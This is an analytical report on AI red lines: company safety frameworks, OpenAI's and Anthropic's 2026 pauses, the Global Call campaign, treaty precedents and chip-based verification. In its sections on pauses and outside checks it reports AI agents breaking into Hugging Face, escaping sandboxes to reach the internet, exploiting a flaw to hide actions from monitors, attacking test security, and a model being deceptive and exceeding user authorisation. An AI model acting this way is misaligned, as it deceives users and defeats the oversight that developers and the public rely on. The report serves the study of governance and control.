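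A rebuttable presumption forbids a use until the developer presents enough evidence that it is acceptable, whereas a licensing official might start undecided. In practice, Russell's approach to behavioural red lines applies this presumption to the release of each system. For example, a developer cannot release a system until they prove that it will not copy itself without permission. The ban on the behaviour itself is absolute, so no evidence could make unauthorised copying acceptable.

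How strict a presumption against a use of AI is depends on the evidence needed to rebut it. It amounts to a ban if nobody can supply that evidence, and it is a formality if a company's own report is enough. A presumption also makes sense only where the objection is about facts. A company might rebut a presumption against emotion recognition in schools by showing that it works and helps pupils, but that evidence would not persuade someone who thinks the state should not monitor children's feelings at all.

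### Which approach suits which risk

Fixed prohibitions are most convincing when what they forbid has almost no legitimate use. If *B* is close to zero, even a moderate *L* justifies a ban, and nobody has to agree on how many systems are dangerous. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. Letting software decide on a nuclear launch is another, because the gain in speed is small compared with the possible loss. Systems that copy themselves beyond their operator's control also qualify, although that ban will be harder to enforce.

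Case-by-case decisions are better when mistakes can be remedied and context determines whether a use is harmful, as with credit scoring, recruitment software and medical chatbots. Courts can compensate some victims, reviewers can learn from errors, and a blanket ban would sacrifice many benefits. EU law roughly follows this division, with a short list of bans and graduated duties for other uses.

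Skills in biology and computer security belong in between, because defenders and researchers need them and the possible losses are very large. Licences or if-then commitments for the strongest models look best here, combined with the defences Narayanan and Kapoor want. If open models catch up within months, the restrictions mostly delay access, and somebody has to use the delay to patch software and screen DNA orders. The argument for restriction is stronger in biology, because a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight.

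Both sides have their most serious arguments and the least evidence on whether to train ever more capable models. Training them could cause a permanent loss, while a ban could forgo most of what people hope for from AI. If researchers would learn how to control such systems during a halt, the reasoning about options favours a halt with conditions for ending it over a permanent ban. Supporters of a permanent ban have to claim either that no evidence could ever be good enough, or that people should not build a superintelligence even if it is safe. Opponents of any halt have to be fairly confident that society would survive the first serious failure.

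## Have AI companies kept to the limits they set themselves?

AI companies have mostly limited themselves through if-then commitments. They made the main ones in 2023 and 2024, when the thresholds still seemed some way off. In 2026 an OpenAI model crossed a threshold at which the company had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. Both companies nevertheless stopped or delayed some of their work.

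### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Samsung, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to a UK government press release. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to check whether its models had breached them, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the text. If safeguards could not keep a risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

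This last promise comes fairly close to a red line. But the commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one accepted a risk that would make the other stop.

The best-known company frameworks are older than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. The summit mostly spread this practice to other companies. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) presented the company's existing framework as part of its progress on the commitments.

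The thresholds describe different dangers. Anthropic's 2024 policy set one for a model that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind's first framework included one for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) for many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

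*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

### Rewriting the rules

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for more powerful models. The company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

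This follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. A company that does not intend to keep a promise should also say so openly. But the new condition removes the pause in a close race, when people worried about competition wanted one most.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It said it could now improve models more often, so it needed faster, automated tests. It also said models were close to being able to cause severe harm, so safeguards would need more planning. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of risk because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

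The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI argues that the world would then already be more dangerous, so its own precautions would achieve less. It may relax them if it can rigorously confirm what the rival has done and doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

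These conditions are stricter than they might have been, and OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it released Astra. Still, a red line cannot depend on what competitors do. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would set the minimum that the others had to exceed.

The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The post also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and the company needed a response sixteen months later.

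### The decision on Astra

If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's rule is that it must halt further development until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI published the rule. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and evaluation met its new security requirements, while many other Astra workloads remained paused. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. On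 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month.

The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong. The model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a finding that made its product harder to sell.

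Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began when OpenAI formally classified the model, the company complied, because by then it had described the safeguards it wanted. But Astra already had its abilities before 1 September, and for 25 days OpenAI believed the model might be Critical while continuing to develop it in part. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that are only forecast to become Critical, and OpenAI added some. It probably kept its rule technically, although a reader who took "halt further development" at face value would have expected OpenAI to stop more of its work on the model.

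OpenAI seems not to have finished the promised update to its framework before it assessed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the thresholds in the 2025 version and did not mention a new one.

The safeguards OpenAI then described had two aims: to stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself. OpenAI stated no pass mark for either aim. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. This does not show that Astra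 was unsafe, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and checks on accounts. But the decision depended heavily on those other defences, which are harder to measure.

OpenAI also tempted both models to attack the security systems around a test instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but even 100 tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

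OpenAI restricted what customers could do with Astra. At first, only a small group of testers got its advanced cybersecurity functions, and the company planned to extend these to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. This is how a capability threshold is supposed to work, but nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the restrictions were strict enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders make the final decision. A committee of the board oversees them.

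### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The pause mostly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The second pause came after an agent reached the internet on 20 September from a supposedly closed environment.

| What stopped | What continued | How long | Position by the end of November |
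|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training, other research and work on products | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Security testing | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October, except for the model involved in the incident |
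| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of earlier models | No fixed term | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | Other work | At least six weeks | Delay announced on 30 November |

The first pause was narrower than some headlines implied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that only some aspects of training had stopped. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Sam Altman said the company was keeping a commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe. Greg Brockman gave a plainer reason in *The Defender’s Window*, writing that the attack had shown that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

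OpenAI wrote that the pause also brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

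The September pause was much broader and had clearer conditions for ending. OpenAI would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming (having testers attack its own defences), according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In those tests, its agents again escaped from their environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them before resuming, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also decided never to resume training the model that caused the incident.

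The same incident suggests that OpenAI broke one of its newer rules. In August it wrote that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September, staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. An automatic stop had failed, and staff were confused about whether they should intervene. The 30-minute limit would have applied only if the alert counted as top priority.

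OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, a few weeks before its planned release. In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users authorised it to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", but also that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety. Weighing that trade-off is a form of case-by-case governance, and it led OpenAI to hold back a flagship product just before its developer conference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited the model as an example of one the company was holding back.

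### Did the limits work?

Supporters of red lines can point out that the companies loosened or rewrote their rules as the rules began to matter. Anthropic gave up its pledge because competitors might not stop. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework when its models approached the highest thresholds, although its stated reason was that the old version did not go far enough. OpenAI's pauses were also short. Eleven days is about 6% of the six months the signatories asked for in 2023. The company had also released its most capable model less than three weeks before the September pause began.

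The companies' defenders can answer that work did stop. OpenAI halted its training and lost time and money, though no law required it to stop and its competitors kept training. A short conditional pause may mean only that engineers fixed the problem quickly. The September tests support this view, because OpenAI found further flaws during the pause and repaired them before it resumed.

The defence is partly convincing, but it supports capability thresholds less than it appears to. A finding that a model might be Critical contributed to the delays in August. In September, however, OpenAI paused a training run because it found that the model could reach the live internet, which its safety case had assumed was impossible. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and it has published no figure for the "bar" the model failed to meet. Incidents and failed tests therefore did at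 least as much to stop work as the companies' announced thresholds. The great deal of bad publicity from its agents' break-ins also gave OpenAI reason to be careful that autumn.

Anthropic's record also suggests that written pledges are a poor guide to behaviour. In February it withdrew its promise to pause, but in November it delayed its next model. OpenAI left its promise to halt at the Critical level in place but went on developing part of Astra. Both companies' decisions seem to have depended mostly on what their leaders thought at the time. That is reassuring only while the leaders are worried, because a red line is meant to hold whatever they think.

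### What outsiders can check

Most of what is known about these pauses comes from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Outsiders can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but not that OpenAI's chips were idle for 11 days. They also cannot check whether OpenAI staff relabelled a forbidden training run as a small experiment, though there is no evidence that staff did so.

OpenAI's framework leaves most outside scrutiny to the company's discretion. OpenAI will have third parties test a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides that a release warrants this and if such testing is "available and feasible". It may also shorten or redact what it publishes. OpenAI covers its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It says the first framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and it can presumably change those practices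 without breaking any law.

Two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it can report only the activity it has detected, so this finding affects how far its reports can be trusted.

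OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified this. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Those evaluators could verify the patches if they were allowed to test the repaired systems. To confirm a pause in training, they would also need records of what had run on the company's chips.

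## Can governments agree on binding red lines and enforce them?

Companies have rewritten their own limits, so campaigners want governments to write red lines into an international treaty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to do so by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, no binding global agreement exists. In late November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments to start discussing something weaker.

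### The campaign and its deadline

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call at a UN meeting in New York on 22 September 2025. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. More than 200 people, ten of them Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026 the campaign had over 300 individual signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and more than 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch. Transformer also doubted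 that the call would lead to concrete rules, mainly because of American opposition.

The signatories wanted the red lines to be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. That gave governments 15 months. Even the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which was unusually quick, took about two years from the first negotiating session to entry into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 17. The organisers themselves hoped only that by the deadline the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing states would start them.

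The organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable ways to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee implementation. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could check that companies and countries complied.

The campaign leaves the list of prohibitions to scientists and diplomats. As evidence that they could agree on one, the organisers report that the same six risk domains came up at each of their six workshops: help with CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. However, *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), The Future Society's report on the London event, leaves out loss of control and children's safety and adds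 autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Its list may be incomplete, but it does not suggest that everyone arrived at the same six.

Even unanimous agreement at the workshops would be weak evidence of what states will sign, because people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably like the idea already, and most of them cannot commit a government. Diplomats from more than twenty countries have talked to the campaign, but those talks do not commit their governments to anything. Governments can also agree that a domain is dangerous and still disagree about what to forbid, as they have for more than a decade over autonomous weapons.

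### From Delhi to Bridgetown

The organisers hoped states would endorse the first red lines at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The 86 countries that signed the summit's statement made no concrete commitment to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). They instead backed voluntary measures, such as a shared library of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons, which Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) describes. The United States signed too, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had just said "We totally reject global governance of AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the American signature as a sign that the text suited the industry, but Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged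 countries to turn them into binding law.

In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the organisers wanted an outcome document with clear and verifiable red lines. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that Guterres told delegates companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people building it. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that he later said 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI. It is unsurprising that they did not draft prohibitions at their first meeting. dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* reports that the next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, which is after the campaign's deadline.

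Governments paid much more attention in September. Early in the month, UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). At the General Assembly, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) adds that on 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

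The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. After Trump and Xi met that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments are also setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to compare methods for testing models and for keeping human judgement in command (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

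The planned US-China AI incident channel could force the two governments to define a serious incident, though it does not forbid anything. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger was an agent entering computers in the other country without permission. If both governments wrote that down, they would have most of the wording for a red line on intrusion. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

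On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and seven AI companies to launch the Paris Call for AI security. Developers that signed promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to interrupt the models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The second promise resembles the Global Call's termination principle, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

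Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The framework would include common testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. These would be useful, but the Global Call's organisers wanted to go beyond managing risks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the request.

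### What exists in December 2026

Existing binding rules are national or regional. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies only to the European market. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must assess whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, but each decides for itself, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

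No AI arrangement that includes both the United States and China is binding. These arrangements are the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, UNESCO's recommendation, the Delhi declaration and the new dialogue. The Brussels Times described the accord that American companies signed at the White House in September as mainly self-regulation. The talks on autonomous weapons have also produced nothing binding.

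*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. This argument had a mild test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. Governments responded with a warning channel and voluntary pledges, perhaps because nobody was badly hurt.

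### What earlier agreements achieved

The Global Call's organisers use historical precedents to argue that states can ban dangerous things together. Most of the precedents below are theirs. The ban on blinding lasers and the pause in genetic engineering are other common examples.

| Agreement | What it forbids | How anyone checks | Who stayed out | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Any further states getting nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea left in 2003 | Mostly: nine states have the weapons, and President Kennedy had feared as many as 25 |
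| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or storing biological weapons | No inspections | Israel, among a few others | No: the Soviet Union cheated for two decades |
| Pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974–75 | Some gene-splicing experiments | Colleagues, journals and funders | No known defectors | Yes, until scientists replaced it with safety rules |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Most production of ozone-depleting chemicals | National reports and measurements of the air | Nobody | Yes, with one large known breach |
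| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, storing or using chemical weapons | Inspections of stockpiles and factories | Egypt and North Korea; Israel never ratified | Mostly: Syria used them after joining |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | No inspections | North Korea and dozens of others | Apparently |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning, 2005 | Human cloning "incompatible with human dignity" | No checks, and not binding | 34 states voted against it | Nobody is known to have cloned a person; research on cloned embryos went on |

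The Biological Weapons Convention should worry campaigners most. The organisers cite it as proof that hostile powers can cooperate, and they did cooperate in negotiating it. But after signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Other states spent much of the 1990s drafting inspection rules, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

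AI is hard to inspect for the same reasons as biotechnology. A data centre can train a medical chatbot or a hacking agent, just as a fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector who looks at the equipment learns little about its purpose, and the owner has secrets to protect.

Inspections made a real difference for chemical weapons by confirming that governments had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. But governments can leave weapons undeclared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, handed over what it had declared, and then attacked its own people with chemical weapons again. The convention's list of chemicals for inspection also went out of date. It did not include the Novichok nerve agents until after Russian agents used one in England in 2018. A similar list for AI would probably go out of date sooner, because AI developers change their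 methods much faster than chemists invent nerve agents.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. But the treaty also let five states keep their nuclear weapons, which many other states still resent. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on a UN agreement on digital cooperation, told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that developing countries had suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. A treaty that allowed only American and Chinese companies to train the strongest models would give them good reason to suspect this.

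The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements. Manufacturers had or could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Outsiders could also detect violations from abroad. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, and later traced much of them to eastern China, after which emissions fell. Trade restrictions could work for AI too, because AI development depends heavily on a few chip suppliers, but there is no safer substitute that does everything a frontier model does.

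Governments began work on a binding treaty against human cloning in 2001. Almost all opposed cloning babies, but some insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, and the treaty failed. The declaration that replaced it passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Campaigners who want one treaty to cover six AI domains similarly risk losing the bans that nearly every government would sign.

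The protocol on blinding lasers avoided this problem. It bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep their rangefinders and other lasers, and states agreed to it before blinding weapons were in wide use. They have apparently kept to it without inspections because they gave up very little. They would also give up very little under a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

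The pause on recombinant DNA research depended on scientists who mostly knew each other and relied on public grants. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health wrote safety rules and could refuse to fund anyone who ignored them. Frontier AI companies do not rely on public grants, so a government would need a different penalty.

The organisers also point to the 1997 treaty against landmines, which middle-sized countries and campaigners created without the biggest military powers. It shows that countries can agree on a treaty without the United States and China. But from 2025 five members that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, withdrew because they wanted the option of using mines. The treaty let them leave with six months' notice. A treaty on AI red lines with a similar exit clause would hold only until a member felt threatened enough to leave.

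### How states could check on each other

The most developed idea for enforcing a limit is to track AI chips. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a government wanted to complete one secretly in six months. About 1,300 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would be enough. They would fit in about 40 server racks and draw nearly 2 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 1,500 American homes use. Satellites can spot the huge sites where companies train frontier models, but 40 racks could go unnoticed in an ordinary office building.

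A register of chips would help more. Suppose a country has declared a million chips, and 1,300 of them have gone to the secret site. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register and ask to see them. Each pick has a 0.13% chance of being a missing chip, so about 2,300 picks, a manageable number, would give them a 95% chance of asking for at least one. This method fails if the chips were never on the register, because smugglers brought them in or a domestic factory did not report them. China makes its own AI chips, so inspectors could not work out how many it has from American export records.

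Inspectors could also visit data centres to check what the declared chips are doing. A developer might save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then pick one interval, repeat that part of the training on computers they trusted, and see whether they got nearly the same result. A match would support the developer's account of that run, but it would not reveal a second run in another building. The visits would also bring foreigners close to a company's most valuable secrets, the objection that blocked inspections for biological weapons. To protect those secrets, both governments could jointly build and guard a sealed facility where the tests run and only the results leave.

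Audits between states would have the same weaknesses as other model audits, and a government could also show inspectors a harmless version of a model while using another. Released models are easier to check because anyone abroad can buy access and test whether they help with biological weapons, much as scientists measured CFC-11 from outside China. These tests would not cover unreleased models, such as the one mainly behind the attack on Hugging Face.

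Governments would have hardly any way to check compliance with the nuclear red line, because no nuclear power would let a rival read the software in its command system. Leaders would have to rely on each other's word and on their shared interest in not starting a war by accident.

Governments also have to enforce the limits once they find a violation. After investigators blamed Syria for chemical attacks, Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect its ally. The United States and China, which host the leading AI developers, both have vetoes too and could block action against themselves. They could still punish each other by cutting off chips or other trade, or by restarting whatever both had agreed to stop. These threats work best when the two are about equally strong, because a government that is far ahead loses less if the deal collapses.

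### What other countries could enforce

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* examines what jurisdictions without a frontier developer could contribute. It reviews the laws and policies of twenty of them, including the EU, for prohibitions, model evaluation, incident reporting, and duties to assess serious risks. One co-author works at The Future Society, which helps run the Global Call, but the results are unfavorable to the campaign.

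Sixteen of the twenty governments have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these governments legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most have built some capacity to study models, but almost none of the bodies that study them can act on what they find.

Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber those on what a system can do by nearly four to one. A red line on use, such as a ban on social scoring, therefore has some precedent in national practice. Loss of control and help with CBRN weapons depend much more on what a system can do, so negotiators would have the least law to build on for some of the gravest risks in the Global Call's six domains.

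The study argues that countries can close many of these gaps at home before there is a treaty, by writing clearer definitions, giving their evaluators real powers, and requiring developers to report incidents. The analyst Anton Leicht, the main sceptic quoted in the study, thinks such countries cannot constrain frontier developers and should concentrate on how people use the models. He has a point about training, since Brazil, for example, cannot shut down a data centre in Texas.

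But countries can still decide what companies may sell to them. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have an "off button" to cut access to a model in an emergency, and wanted such protection to be a condition of sale. A company might leave Barbados over that demand, but it would be more reluctant to lose the EU, Japan and Canada together.

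Restricting market access enforces some red lines better than others. The study cites an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more safety documents for European customers. More documents would not satisfy a rule that requires the model itself to behave differently, for instance by never helping with a biological weapon. The company would have to build a separate version or change the one it sells to everybody. Market restrictions would still not stop it from training a more dangerous model and keeping it in-house, which only the government where it operates could prevent.
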